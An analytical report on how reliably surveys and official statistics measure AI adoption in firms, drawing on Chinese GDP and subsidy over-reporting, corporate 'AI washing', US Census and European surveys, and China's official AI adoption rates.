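Here Y is the province's true output, Y′ is the output it reports, t is the tax rate and c is the share of reported output that it must send to the centre. Suppose true output is 1,000 billion yuan, t is 20% and c is 10%. A province that reports its output accurately keeps 100 billion yuan, while one that reports 1,100 billion keeps only 90 billion. Officials who badly want promotion may accept this loss, but it limits how much they exaggerate. An AI adoption target usually carries no such penalty, and where subsidies depend on the figure, over-reporting brings in money.

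If the tax rate and enforcement stay the same, tax revenue from industry should grow about as fast as industrial output. Until 2007 revenue grew faster than output, as enforcement improved. From 2009 to 2016 revenue grew by about 5.3% a year, about 3.4 percentage points slower than official industrial output. Chen and colleagues replaced the official growth of industry, construction, and wholesale and retail trade with estimates based on tax revenue. This lowered average annual GDP growth for 2010 to 2016, before adjusting for inflation, from 11.5% to about 9.7%.

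Their second method measured how local output before 2008 was related to indicators such as electricity use, rail freight, trade, tax revenue and satellite data on night lights. They then applied that relationship to later indicators to predict later output. A version without the tax and light data lowered estimated growth by only 0.62 percentage points a year.

David Dollar, another economist who commented on the paper, traced almost all of the disagreement between the methods to 2010 and 2011. For those two years, the tax method implied that official growth was 3.3 points too high, and the second method that it was 0.4 points too low. Dollar suspected that tax revenue had slowed because tax exemptions for exporters changed during the financial crisis, which was unrelated to false reporting. For 2012 to 2016, the two methods gave similar overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points. Dollar concluded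 that an overstatement of about 1 point was robust and that the second method was probably easier to defend.

In the published discussion, Chang-Tai Hsieh, one of the paper's authors, replied that the paper used tax revenue before export rebates and that exporters' exemptions took the form of rebates. Hsieh also said that official growth was not far from the truth, since nobody could doubt that the economy had grown quickly. Dollar's figure of about 1 point seems safer to use because it doesn't depend on what happened to exporters' taxes during the crisis.

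Xiong noted that Liaoning, Tianjin and Inner Mongolia had admitted to inflating tax revenue as well as GDP. These admissions also call for some caution, because they typically came after corruption allegations had brought down the previous leaders, and lower figures helped the new leaders obtain more money from the central government.

Over six years, overstating annual growth by 0.62 points would leave GDP about 3% too high, and overstating it by 1.8 points would leave it about 11% too high. Chen and colleagues find that the NBS adjustment was roughly right until 2007 or 2008, after which local exaggeration increased but the adjustment stayed at about 5% of GDP. A forecaster who audits AI adoption once and applies the same correction for years could make the same mistake.

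The exaggeration also varied by province. Dollar points out that neither method showed much distortion in the big coastal provinces of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Shandong. In ten provinces of the north-east and interior, both methods showed an overstatement of at least 5% by 2015. Xiong adds that fast-growing provinces may even underreport, to keep something in reserve for a bad year. If AI reporting follows this pattern, a single national correction would reduce Guangdong's figures too much and Liaoning's too little.

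The comparison is limited mainly because AI use has no equivalent of the value-added tax records that cover nearly all industrial output. A working AI system may leave only a software bill, or no separate record if it came with a machine.

### Company claims about AI

AI washing means exaggerating how much AI a firm has or how good it is, usually to investors or customers. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) lists several forms. A company may relabel a rules-based workflow as "AI-powered", advertise a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work, or add a ready-made model that changes no outcome. The last is nominal adoption even though the AI is real.

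Share prices give companies an incentive to overstate their use of AI. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) studied about 2,300 Chinese listed companies outside finance and information technology from 2018 to mid-2025. When a company's AI talk was one standard deviation higher, its shares gained about 1.3% more around an earnings announcement. Over the following 180 days, talk had no reliable effect on returns, but AI investment did.

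Wen and Guo measured companies' talk about AI by counting AI terms in their reports and presentations, and by having an AI model score how far the text exaggerated what the accompanying charts showed. They measured investment by combining the share of patents that were for inventions, spending on software and similar assets, and the share of pay going to R&D staff. Companies that talked more about AI also invested more. But when Wen and Guo compared each company with itself over time, an increase in talk did not predict higher investment during the next year. Among companies that had trouble raising money, more talk predicted slightly less investment.

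Wen and Guo label 12.4% of their quarterly observations as AI washing, but this figure doesn't measure the rate of false claims. An observation earns the label if the company is in the top 30% of its industry for talk about AI and the bottom 50% for later investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, 15% of observations would qualify by chance (0.3 × 0.5), even if every company were honest. The investment measure also isn't specific to AI, so a mine that rents driverless trucks could score badly and a drug company with many patents but no AI could score well.

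The result on changes over time is more useful than the 12.4%. If a steelmaker's annual report suddenly mentions AI much more often, that alone is little reason to expect more investment. A company's history may be a better guide. Wen and Guo found that the companies they labelled as AI washers had also discussed blockchain and the metaverse unusually often in earlier years, with no sign that related business followed.

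Some of the inflation comes from the people who count AI terms rather than from the companies. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) sorts documents from 6,934 US public companies by whether they contain a substantiated claim about the company's own AI, a weak claim, or no valid claim. In a hand-checked sample, 49% of the documents found by keyword contained a substantiated claim, and the full classification raised this share to 94%. The typical gap between the share of companies that mentioned AI and the share with a substantiated claim was 21 percentage points.

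In the early years, many false matches were unrelated acronyms. Later, most came from companies discussing other people's AI, for example as a risk or a trend among competitors. A keyword count can therefore rise when more companies discuss AI, even if no additional company uses it. "Substantiated" means only that the document gives evidence, not that anyone has visited the plant.

### Why an industry correlation can't validate a claim

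Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, tried to measure the depth of AI use from the annual reports of large US companies. They had an AI model read the paragraphs about AI and score each company from 1 (no sign of current adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of its strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4 (AI used in production with an expected financial benefit). The share scoring 4 or 5 was 77% in software and services but far lower in the physical economy: 23% in transportation, 9% in energy, 6% in capital goods, 3% in utilities and zero in materials.

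US law forbids materially false statements in these reports, which should deter outright invention but does less to prevent vague optimism. Yu and colleagues give FedEx as an example of a 4, but the passage they quote is mostly about "creating new opportunities" and testing driverless vehicles and sorting robots. Much of this would count as a trial on the ladder from access to reorganisation.

To validate the scores, Yu and colleagues compared industry averages with the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use and found a correlation of 0.76. The correlation with card-payment data from the financial technology company Ramp was 0.87 in 2025. These results suggest that the scores rank industries reasonably well. They provide very little evidence of whether any one company's claim is true, because errors about individual companies can cancel out in an average.

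Imagine three industries in which companies' claims are completely unrelated to whether they use AI, except that each industry has the right number of claims:

| Industry | Firms | Firms that use AI | Firms that claim to | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| Retail | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Mining | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The correlation between AI use and claimed use across the three industries is 1.0, but nine of the ten mining companies that claim to use AI do not. The claims would be useful for ranking industries by AI use, but not for identifying which mining companies use it.

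A high correlation doesn't rule out general exaggeration either. If the number of claims rose by half in every industry, to 90, 45 and 15, the correlation would still be 1.0. Yu and colleagues also warn that the samples differ, because the Census survey covers businesses of all sizes and Ramp's customers are mostly smaller companies. To validate individual claims, researchers would need to compare each company's score with independent evidence from that company, such as a site visit or system logs.

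### Patents and job advertisements

A patent is harder to obtain than a paragraph in an annual report is to write. Wen and Guo give invention patents more weight than utility models, a lesser kind of patent, because invention patents in China undergo substantive examination. In the US data, *What Corporate AI Text Measures* finds that a company's earlier claims about its own AI are associated with later AI patents, while a raw count of AI keywords is not. This supports sorting claims by evidence, although the sorted claims did not improve predictions for companies outside the group used to build the model.

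Patents measure invention, and most of the physical economy will buy AI that someone else invented. Patent counts can therefore miss a farm with an excellent automated irrigation system but include dozens of filings for a product that no farm uses. Patents are better evidence about the companies that sell industrial AI than about their customers.

Job advertisements are a closer measure of AI use, because a firm that wants to build or run AI systems often needs specialists. Wen and Guo cite a 2025 US study by Li, which used AI-related hiring as a measure of what companies actually did. When Li compared each company with itself over time, past AI talk barely predicted later hiring of AI staff. This agrees with the Chinese result and uses a measure more specific to AI.

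But a company can also easily add "AI" to the title of an advertisement for an ordinary software job, or advertise a post and never fill it. Evidence that specialists joined and stayed would be harder to fake. Hiring data also miss firms whose vendor installs and maintains the system, which may be common in mines and small factories, so a lack of AI jobs is weak evidence that a plant has no AI.

### The range of inflation

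The four cases measure inflation in different units, so averaging them would make no sense.

| Case | Estimated inflation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate R&D | 24% of reported R&D | A fall in other expenses at the tax threshold |
| Electric vehicles | About 1% of inspected vehicles, and 3% to 30% of subsidies | Government inspections |
| Economic growth | 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year | Tax revenue, electricity use, freight and trade |
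| AI in company documents | About half of keyword matches lacked a substantiated claim | People reading the documents |

Reports were generally less inflated where the thing reported was harder to fake. Few of the inspected vehicles were missing, about a quarter of the R&D was relabelled, and about half of the mentions of AI lacked a substantiated claim. In the Chinese cases, vehicle sales, research spending and GDP all actually rose, though research spending and GDP rose by less than the reports implied.

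A forecaster can turn these shares into a rough range for AI adoption. In the earlier example, 34% of firms report using AI, and 95% of genuine adopters report it. If 3% of the reported adopters were not genuine, the true adoption rate would be 35% and the false-positive rate about 2%. If 24% were not genuine, as with R&D, the true rate would be 27% and the false-positive rate 11%. If half were not genuine, the true rate would be 18% and the false-positive rate 21%.

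Inflation in unaudited answers about whether a firm uses AI is probably towards the upper end of this range, because claiming to use it takes no more than a sentence in an annual report. Inflation could be higher still when the aim is to measure genuine integration, because some firms that truthfully answer "yes" have adopted AI only nominally. The documented cases also exclude exaggeration that nobody detected. On the other hand, researchers tend to study programmes that already look suspicious, so ordinary reporting may be more honest than these examples.

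## Surveys of firms and workers

US businesses get no grant for telling the Census Bureau they use AI, and no official misses a target if they say they don't. Exaggeration should therefore be a smaller problem than in the Chinese cases, but the results still vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve Board, compares three surveys from late 2025. In one, 18% of firms had adopted AI; in another, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs; and in the third, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce. Much of this spread comes from who answers, what the question includes and how researchers weight the answers.

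### The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey

The main source on US firms is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and splits it into six panels. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks. Answering is voluntary, and the Bureau does not edit the answers.

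About 20,000 businesses, or one in ten of those contacted, replied to each round in late 2025. The Bureau adjusts its results for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it can't adjust for interest in AI. If 18% of firms used AI, and 12% of those firms replied compared with 9% of the others, the survey would give a rate of 23%, even if every reply were accurate.

The survey also leaves out crop and livestock farms and railways. A business with sites in more than one sector counts towards the national rate but not any sector's rate, so a company with both a mine and a smelter appears in neither the mining figure nor the manufacturing one. Large companies are more likely to span sectors and also use more AI, so the published rates for these industries probably miss some of their heaviest users.

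In November 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions". The change raised the measured adoption rate proportionally more in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole. Allen's figures imply that the rate rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services, such as law and consulting. Few manufacturers can have adopted AI in the few weeks between the two versions, so most of those counted under the new question would not have been counted under the old one. Sector rates are also imprecise, with standard errors of one to three percentage points according to Goldschlag.

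The trend since then is easier to interpret because the wording stayed the same for almost a year. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census data, shows national use rising from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Larger firms increased their lead. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 41% over the last six of those surveys, up from around 30% in February. Because the question didn't change and firms had no new reward for saying yes, most of this growth is probably real, though some firms may only have noticed AI they already had.

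The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October, after an executive order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The question now uses the new name, with a note that it was formerly called AI, and gives new examples, including computer vision for quality control. The old examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition, which would not remind a factory manager of cameras used to inspect products.

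The headline rate hardly changed in the first two rounds with the new wording, at 24.2% and 25.0%. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of businesses now answered "do not know", compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen gives for late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. The name may have confused some users while the examples prompted others to say yes, leaving the total about the same. If 25% say yes and 13.9% don't know, the true rate among respondents could be from 25% to 39%, even before allowing for wrong answers.

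Firms also report whether they expect to use AI within six months. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these expectations with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. By the fourth quarter of 2025, the gap was much smaller. Just over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% reported using it two quarters later. Expectations could predict use less accurately in a country with an adoption target, since a firm can satisfy officials by promising to adopt AI later.

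### Functions, tasks and factories

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added a longer set of AI questions to the survey, and about 117,000 businesses replied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32% when weighted by employment. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%).

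Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to involve AI. In these functions AI would make or move physical goods, so a manufacturer in the 18% is more likely to be using AI to write advertisements than to inspect parts. Bonney and colleagues also found that manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade lagged behind information, finance and professional services. The survey excludes farms and covers only the rest of the farming sector, such as forestry and support services, so its estimates for that sector are of little use for measuring AI adoption on farms. Bonney and colleagues withheld the sector's employment-weighted rate because of data quality concerns.

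The supplement also covered what workers do with generative AI. About 23% of firms reported that their staff used it, five percentage points more than reported using AI in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers who used AI even though the firm did not report using it in a business function. The most common task was writing and editing (85%), followed by searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). In 65% of cases, workers used AI for no more than three tasks.

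McElheran and colleagues found that 22.8% of manufacturing plants used some AI in 2021, based on a mandatory Census survey of about 28,500 plants that was designed to study industrial AI. That is more than four times the share of manufacturing firms that reported using AI in production in September 2025.

Most factories very probably did not abandon AI between the two surveys. The rates differ partly because a plant survey counts a company with 30 plants up to 30 times, while a firm survey counts it once. Someone at a plant may also know about software in its machines that a general question with office examples could miss. McElheran and colleagues found that adoption was far lower when they weighted it by how intensively plants used AI. Their survey may be better than the BTOS at finding AI in factories, but its headline rate includes many plants that barely used it.

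### Why workers and executives give higher figures

Allen takes the worker figure from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks a nationally representative sample about generative AI every quarter. The executive figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The U.S. Census Bureau also surveys workers, and found that 55% had used AI on the job (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

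| Survey | Who answers | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, December 2025 | About 20,000 businesses per round | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | 5,000 to 6,000 people | Generative AI used for the job, with no time limit | 41% of workers |
| Census household survey, March 2026 | Workers | AI ever used for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% of workers |
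| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | 1,032 executives | Any of seven kinds of AI technology | Firms employing 78% of workers |

The two worker surveys agree more closely than their headline figures of 55% and 41% suggest. In the household survey, 70% of those who had ever used AI at work had used it in the past week and 24% had used it every day, which is 39% and 13% of all workers. The Real-Time Population Survey, four months earlier, found 35% and 12%. People who seldom use AI therefore account for most of the gap between the headline figures. The household survey's list of 11 tasks probably helps them remember occasional use.

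Weighting explains part of the gap between the two business surveys. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use more AI. Allen thinks this accounts for a considerable share of the difference between 18% and 78%. Bonney and colleagues' results suggest it accounts for less than a quarter, since weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate only from 18% to 32%. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate was 37% by May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

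The examples probably matter more. The Atlanta Fed's list for executives includes autonomous vehicles, robotics, image processing and data processing with machine learning. When it counts only large language models, the technology behind chatbots, its adoption figure falls from 78% to 54%. The 24-point difference comes from firms that use something else on the list but no language model. A car-parts maker with a 20-year-old welding robot could reasonably tick "robotics", although the robot may only repeat movements that an engineer programmed.

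That still leaves a 22-point gap between 54% and the Census Bureau's 32%, even though the 32% covers all kinds of AI. Part of the gap may come from the respondents. The person who fills in a Census form may not know what other departments do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, argue that senior executives have the best view of their own firms. But Allen notes that executives may also feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. Early in the chatbot boom, respondents may instead have felt pressure to understate their use of AI, because firms worried about security. If so, some of the growth in reported use since then comes from people becoming more willing to admit it.

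Allen also suggests that firms used to the old Census question may still assume the Bureau only wants to know about substantial uses. The BTOS would then measure AI use more strictly than its wording implies, which is closer to what a forecaster of production needs. But the survey's trend would be less reliable, because respondents who see only the new question may gradually adopt a looser standard.

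There is better evidence that firms underreport their workers' use of generative AI. Weighted by employment, 41% of firms in the Census supplement reported that their workers used it. If 35% of all workers used it in a given week, and all of them worked at those firms, then 86% of the firms' employees must have used it. That is hard to believe, because those firms also employ drivers, cleaners and machine operators. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, and some people may exaggerate their own use, but the simplest explanation is that many firms don't know their workers use it. Most of the unreported use is probably for writing and searching rather than production.

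Worker surveys can mislead about factories for the same reason. Allen's figures imply that generative AI use among manufacturing workers rose from 25% to about 40% in the year to November 2025. Gallup's figure is similar, at 38%, but it counts anyone who uses AI at least a few times a year, according to eWeek's *Which Jobs Are Using AI the Most?* Manufacturers also employ accountants, buyers and sales staff, and Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* finds that generative AI is used for work on screens. The Census household survey found relatively few workers using AI to manage logistics or supply chains. A worker survey could also show less AI use in a mine after the mine automated its haulage, because the driverless trucks would have no drivers to survey.

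Researchers sometimes fill such gaps with "exposure" scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, but these scores can be far off for individual occupations. Equitable Growth found that they explain roughly half of the variation in use between occupations, yet they predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, when only 16.8% did.

The highest figures come from surveys of large organisations. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The result may be accurate for the respondents' organisations, but it is very weak evidence of AI use at a typical manufacturer.

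### Why Europe looks ahead of the United States, and behind it

International comparisons also depend on whether surveys cover workers or firms. US workers are more likely to use AI than European ones. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that 12% of workers in 35 European countries used generative AI for their jobs, based on data collected mostly in the first half of 2024, while a US survey late that year found 26%. But when researchers compared firms, Europe appeared to be ahead.

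The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick et al., 2026) attributes most of this reversal to differences in the survey questions. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that lists eight AI technologies and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them for any business purpose. The old US question covered only the production of goods and services. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and just 21% for production.

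In early 2025, about 7% of US firms used AI in producing goods or services. The comparable EU average was about 4%, and only Austria and Sweden had higher rates than the United States.

Bick and co-authors then estimated what share of US firms would have reported using AI if asked a broader question. Across European countries, the rate of AI use for any purpose was on average five times the rate for production. Applying the relationship between the two rates to the United States, they predicted that 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, roughly the same as in the Netherlands.

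The Census Bureau's new wording tested that estimate a few months later and produced a rate of 17%. By then the rate for production had reached 10%, from which the European pattern would predict a rate of 45% for any purpose, so the new wording added only 7 of the predicted 35 points. The 17% is still close to the European average, which is around 20% if the rate for any purpose is five times the 4% for production. Question wording explains most of Europe's apparent lead, but correcting for it doesn't show that US firms are far ahead.

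Bick and co-authors suspect that the list of eight technologies explains some of the remaining difference, because it reminds firms of more kinds of AI. They rule out the European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees as an explanation, since leaving those firms out of the US data changes little.

The word "services" in the old US question may also be responsible. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is producing a service, so it could have answered yes. A European firm chooses from a list of purposes, and a lawyer might not count drafting a contract under "production processes". This would explain why the new wording raised the US rate by only about half in professional services but more than doubled it in manufacturing. If so, the European ratio is a poor guide to the US economy as a whole, though it may work better for factories.

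Worker and firm rates within Europe are also hard to compare. Henseke found that the share of workers using generative AI ranged from under 3% to about a quarter across countries, and checked these rates against Eurostat's data on firms. Such a check can support a ranking of countries, but not the level of AI use. In a country with ten firms of ten workers each, where 12% of workers use AI, the 12 users could all work at two firms, or every firm could have at least one. The share of firms with a user could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

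Some national adoption rates are rising quickly. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 38 per cent used Artificial Intelligence technologies in 2025* (2025) reported a rise of 14 percentage points in one year. The rate in the information and communication industry was 80%, so the national figure is a poor guide to adoption in Finnish paper mills. The OECD's *AI in manufacturing* describes adoption in EU manufacturing as modest and highly fragmented.

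### Survey designs that discourage exaggeration

The US and European surveys work reasonably well without strong safeguards because respondents have little reason to lie. A survey in a country with an adoption target needs stronger safeguards, especially if the agency collecting the answers is part of the government that set the target, as with China's statistical returns.

Anonymity is the simplest protection against false answers. If nobody can trace an answer, a firm can't use it to win a subsidy or embarrass a local official. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is confidential rather than anonymous. Each business has its own access code, but the Bureau publishes only totals and takes steps to prevent readers from identifying respondents. Unlike anonymity, confidentiality makes it possible to visit a firm and check its answer. But it works only if firms trust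 the agency, so a university or a foreign research institute may get more honest answers than a ministry.

A list experiment hides each respondent's individual answers, even from the researcher. The researcher randomly divides plants into two groups and gives each a list of statements, such as "we export" and "we run a night shift". Managers report only how many are true. One group's list also includes "AI makes decisions on our production line". If managers in that group report an average of 2.4 true statements and the others report 2.1, the difference implies that about 30% of plants have such a system. If 45% say yes to a direct question, about 15 points of that are probably exaggeration.

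List experiments are less precise than direct questions. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 plants, the estimate of 30% has a standard error of about six percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question to all 1,000. Matching that precision would take about 20,000 plants, as many replies as the Census Bureau gets in a round. Honest mistakes also affect list experiments, since a manager who believes that an old temperature controller is AI will still count it. The surveys discussed here all ask about AI directly, so list experiments remain untested for measuring industrial adoption.

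Interviewing both a manager and a worker at the same firm can catch misreported adoption. If the manager reports an AI scheduling system but the shift supervisor has never used it, adoption is probably nominal. If the supervisor uses a tool that the manager doesn't know about, the firm is underreporting. The interviewer should choose the worker, because a manager with something to hide would pick someone who would support the manager's account.

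Researchers have tried parts of this design on AI. Henseke cites a study by Arntz and colleagues, using linked employer-employee data from Germany, which found that workers often adopt AI informally and on their own initiative. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in four countries and employees in the US the same questions. Executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. Parallel surveys like this show that people in different jobs see AI differently, but they do not show who is right about a particular plant.

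Asking follow-up questions about a named system costs less than a second interview. An interviewer can ask what the system is called, which line it runs on, when it last ran, who maintains it and what staff did the last time it failed. A manager who has relabelled old software as AI may still have good answers, but one who made up the system will find it harder. Researchers can also add a fictitious product to a list of AI tools and use the share of firms that claim to use it as a rough measure of careless or false answers.

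Some existing surveys ask for more than a yes or no. The Census supplement asks about 15 business functions. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) combines a survey with in-depth interviews and covers how often firms use AI, what share of their staff use it and in which business areas. These questions provide more detail about adoption, but firms still report their own use.

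Only a site visit can check survey answers against what is happening in the plant, and none of the large surveys described here includes such visits. If auditors visited 100 randomly chosen plants among those that reported AI in production and found genuine integration in 60, the true share among such plants would probably be between 50% and 70%. Auditors would also need to visit some plants that reported no AI, to find out how much embedded AI the survey missed. They could reduce staging by choosing the plants at short notice and asking for the previous month's logs. A firm can switch on an idle system for a visitor, but it would have more trouble faking a month of records of rejected parts.

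### How much surveys reveal about depth

Surveys show fairly well that most AI use is shallow. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of all the firms reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. If every firm that reported an effect used AI, about one in six AI-using firms reported one. Henseke likewise found no clearly detectable effect of generative AI on the mix of tasks that European workers reported.

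Staffing changes, one sign of genuine integration, were also rare. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports the Census supplement's results for the previous six months. AI had increased employment at 2.3% of firms and reduced it at 2.0%, while 95.7% saw no change. These percentages appear to cover only firms that use AI, because 5.4% reported a change when the Bureau asked the same question two years earlier, although only about 5% of all firms were using AI at the time. If so, AI had changed staffing at about 0.8% of all US firms by early 2026.

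The share that had genuinely integrated AI may be higher than 0.8%. An AI camera that catches more defects can improve quality without changing the number of workers, and a growing firm may use AI to avoid hiring and not report that as a reduction. The answers also date from the winter of 2025–26, and the share of US firms using AI has since risen by about seven percentage points.

The European figure for AI use in production may be the best survey measure of AI in physical processes, because the survey asks firms what they use AI for as well as whether they use it. The figure is still sensitive to small reporting errors. If 4% of firms report AI in production, but only 95% of users report it and 2% of non-users report it wrongly, the true rate is only 2.2%. If the same 4% report it, but no non-users do and 40% of users fail to mention it, perhaps because a supplier built it into a machine,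 the true rate is 6.7%. Plant visits would help a forecaster choose between these figures more than a larger sample would.

It would be better to ask managers what would happen if the AI stopped working for a week. Answers such as "we would hire inspectors" or "the line would stop" would distinguish integration from regular use far better than the number of functions using AI does. Managers could still exaggerate, but asking about the last breakdown would give an auditor a date, a production line and a repair record to check.

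## China's official adoption figures

Chinese manufacturers report their AI use under their own names to a government that has set a target for it. Between July and December 2026, Chinese officials and state research institutes published four different rates of AI use, from 10.6% to over 80%, along with counts of "smart factories".

| Figure | Publisher | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
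| Over 80% ("overall penetration rate") | NDRC | No definition given | "Key industries", without a list |
| 34.2% (key-scenario application rate) | National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | AI use in selected manufacturing activities, with no unit given | Manufacturing, with no unit given |
| Over 30% | MIIT | Firms that apply AI, with no minimum given | Above-scale manufacturers |
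| 10.6% | The same research centre | Firms that use large models to support "business innovation" | Above-scale manufacturers |
| Over 56,000 basic-level smart factories | MIIT | Plants that meet a standard for digital equipment | No denominator |
| 15 leading-level smart factories | MIIT | Plants that national experts selected | No denominator |

### Four rates of AI use

The NDRC's 80% figure is the hardest to interpret. Xinhua doesn't name the key industries or say whether the rate is a share of firms, industries or something else. The article also quotes Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, from a recent press conference. The quotation matches a briefing on 3 November, but a news report on that briefing, 每日经济新闻's *我国人工智能发展速度及应用规模全球领先* (2026), doesn't include the figure. Wang instead cited the 56,000 smart factories as a sign that AI was reaching industry. According to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案*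 (2026), Wang also announced plans for a guide to classifying AI application scenarios, so the NDRC had apparently not yet decided how to classify the uses of AI that its rate covers.

If the 80% is a share of firms, the key industries must be a small part of manufacturing. Suppose 31% of manufacturers use AI, which fits MIIT's "over 30%", including 80% of those in key industries and 10% of the others. The key industries would then contain only 30% of manufacturers. The NDRC may instead have counted industries where at least some firms use AI, or included digital upgrades that involve no AI. Rates this high are normal for digitalisation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption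 stage* (2026).

The 34.2% comes from a report that the research centre, an institute under MIIT, released at a manufacturing convention in September. *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026) says the rate covers the first half of 2026 and is 5.5 percentage points higher than the year before, but gives no formula. A scenario is a defined activity in a factory, such as digital planning of its layout, so the rate could be the share of firms that use AI in at least one key scenario, or the share of all firms' key scenarios in which AI is used. If 100 factories have ten key scenarios each, and 34 of the factories use AI in only one, the first rate is 34% and the second is 3.4%.

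The 34.2% is probably a share of firms rather than of scenarios, unless the centre's sample consists of unusually advanced firms. If only about a third of firms use AI at all, as MIIT's rate indicates, AI could be used in a third of all scenarios only if nearly every adopter used it in nearly every key scenario. That is implausible, since Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) reports that even the 15 leading-level factories use AI in just over 70% of their scenarios.

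The similar numbers are easy to confuse. Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026) reported in English that more than 30% of above-scale manufacturers had adopted AI. This matches a separate rate that MIIT's chief engineer gave in July, reported in 第一财经's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026), so it does not appear to be a mistranslation of the key-scenario rate. Economic Daily lists the two rates side by side. In October the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) also used the key-scenario rate, which its spokesman put at over one-third in 第一财经's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026).

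Officials also use different denominators for the firm rate. Two weeks before the chief engineer spoke, another MIIT official gave the same "over 30%" for above-scale industrial firms, according to 第一财经's *我国规上工业企业人工智能应用普及率已超30%* (2026). Industrial firms include mines and power companies as well as manufacturers. Both statements could be true, but a forecaster can't tell whether MIIT has a rate that includes mining or one official used the wrong word.

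The 10.6% figure has the clearest unit because it is a share of above-scale manufacturers. If 30% to 35% of them use some AI, only about a third of those users have large models in their business. Most of the AI that Chinese manufacturers report must then be something else, such as machine vision or forecasting software. Language models were far more common among AI users in the Atlanta Fed's survey of US executives, where their adoption rate was about 70% of the rate for any AI. The Chinese figure probably leaves out casual chatbot use because it counts only firms that use a model for "business innovation", though firms may interpret that phrase loosely.

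### Form 109

The NBS collects its own data on AI through Form 109, an annual return on information technology. The form for 2025 appears in the Beijing statistics bureau's *数字经济统计监测制度* (2026). Above-scale industrial firms, qualified builders, property developers and the larger firms in trade, catering and services must file it, but farms and small factories don't have to. Firms had until 16 March 2026 to submit the form online, and provincial bureaus had until 15 April to check the returns and send them to the NBS.

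Each firm enters its name and its 18-character registration code. It also names its head, its head of statistics and the person who completed the form, with a telephone number. Three of the 17 questions concern AI, and firms can tick several boxes for each:

- **Technologies.** The options are text analysis, speech recognition, text or speech generation, image recognition, process optimisation or decision support with AI robots, machine learning and data mining, and driverless technology such as robots and drones.
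- **Uses.** Firms choose from marketing, production, office work, management decisions, logistics, network security and human resources.
- **Origin.** A firm may have developed its AI, adapted commercial or open-source software, bought a finished product or hired an outside service.

Each list also includes "other" and "none". The technologies resemble those in the European Union's survey, so researchers could in principle compare the results with Europe's.

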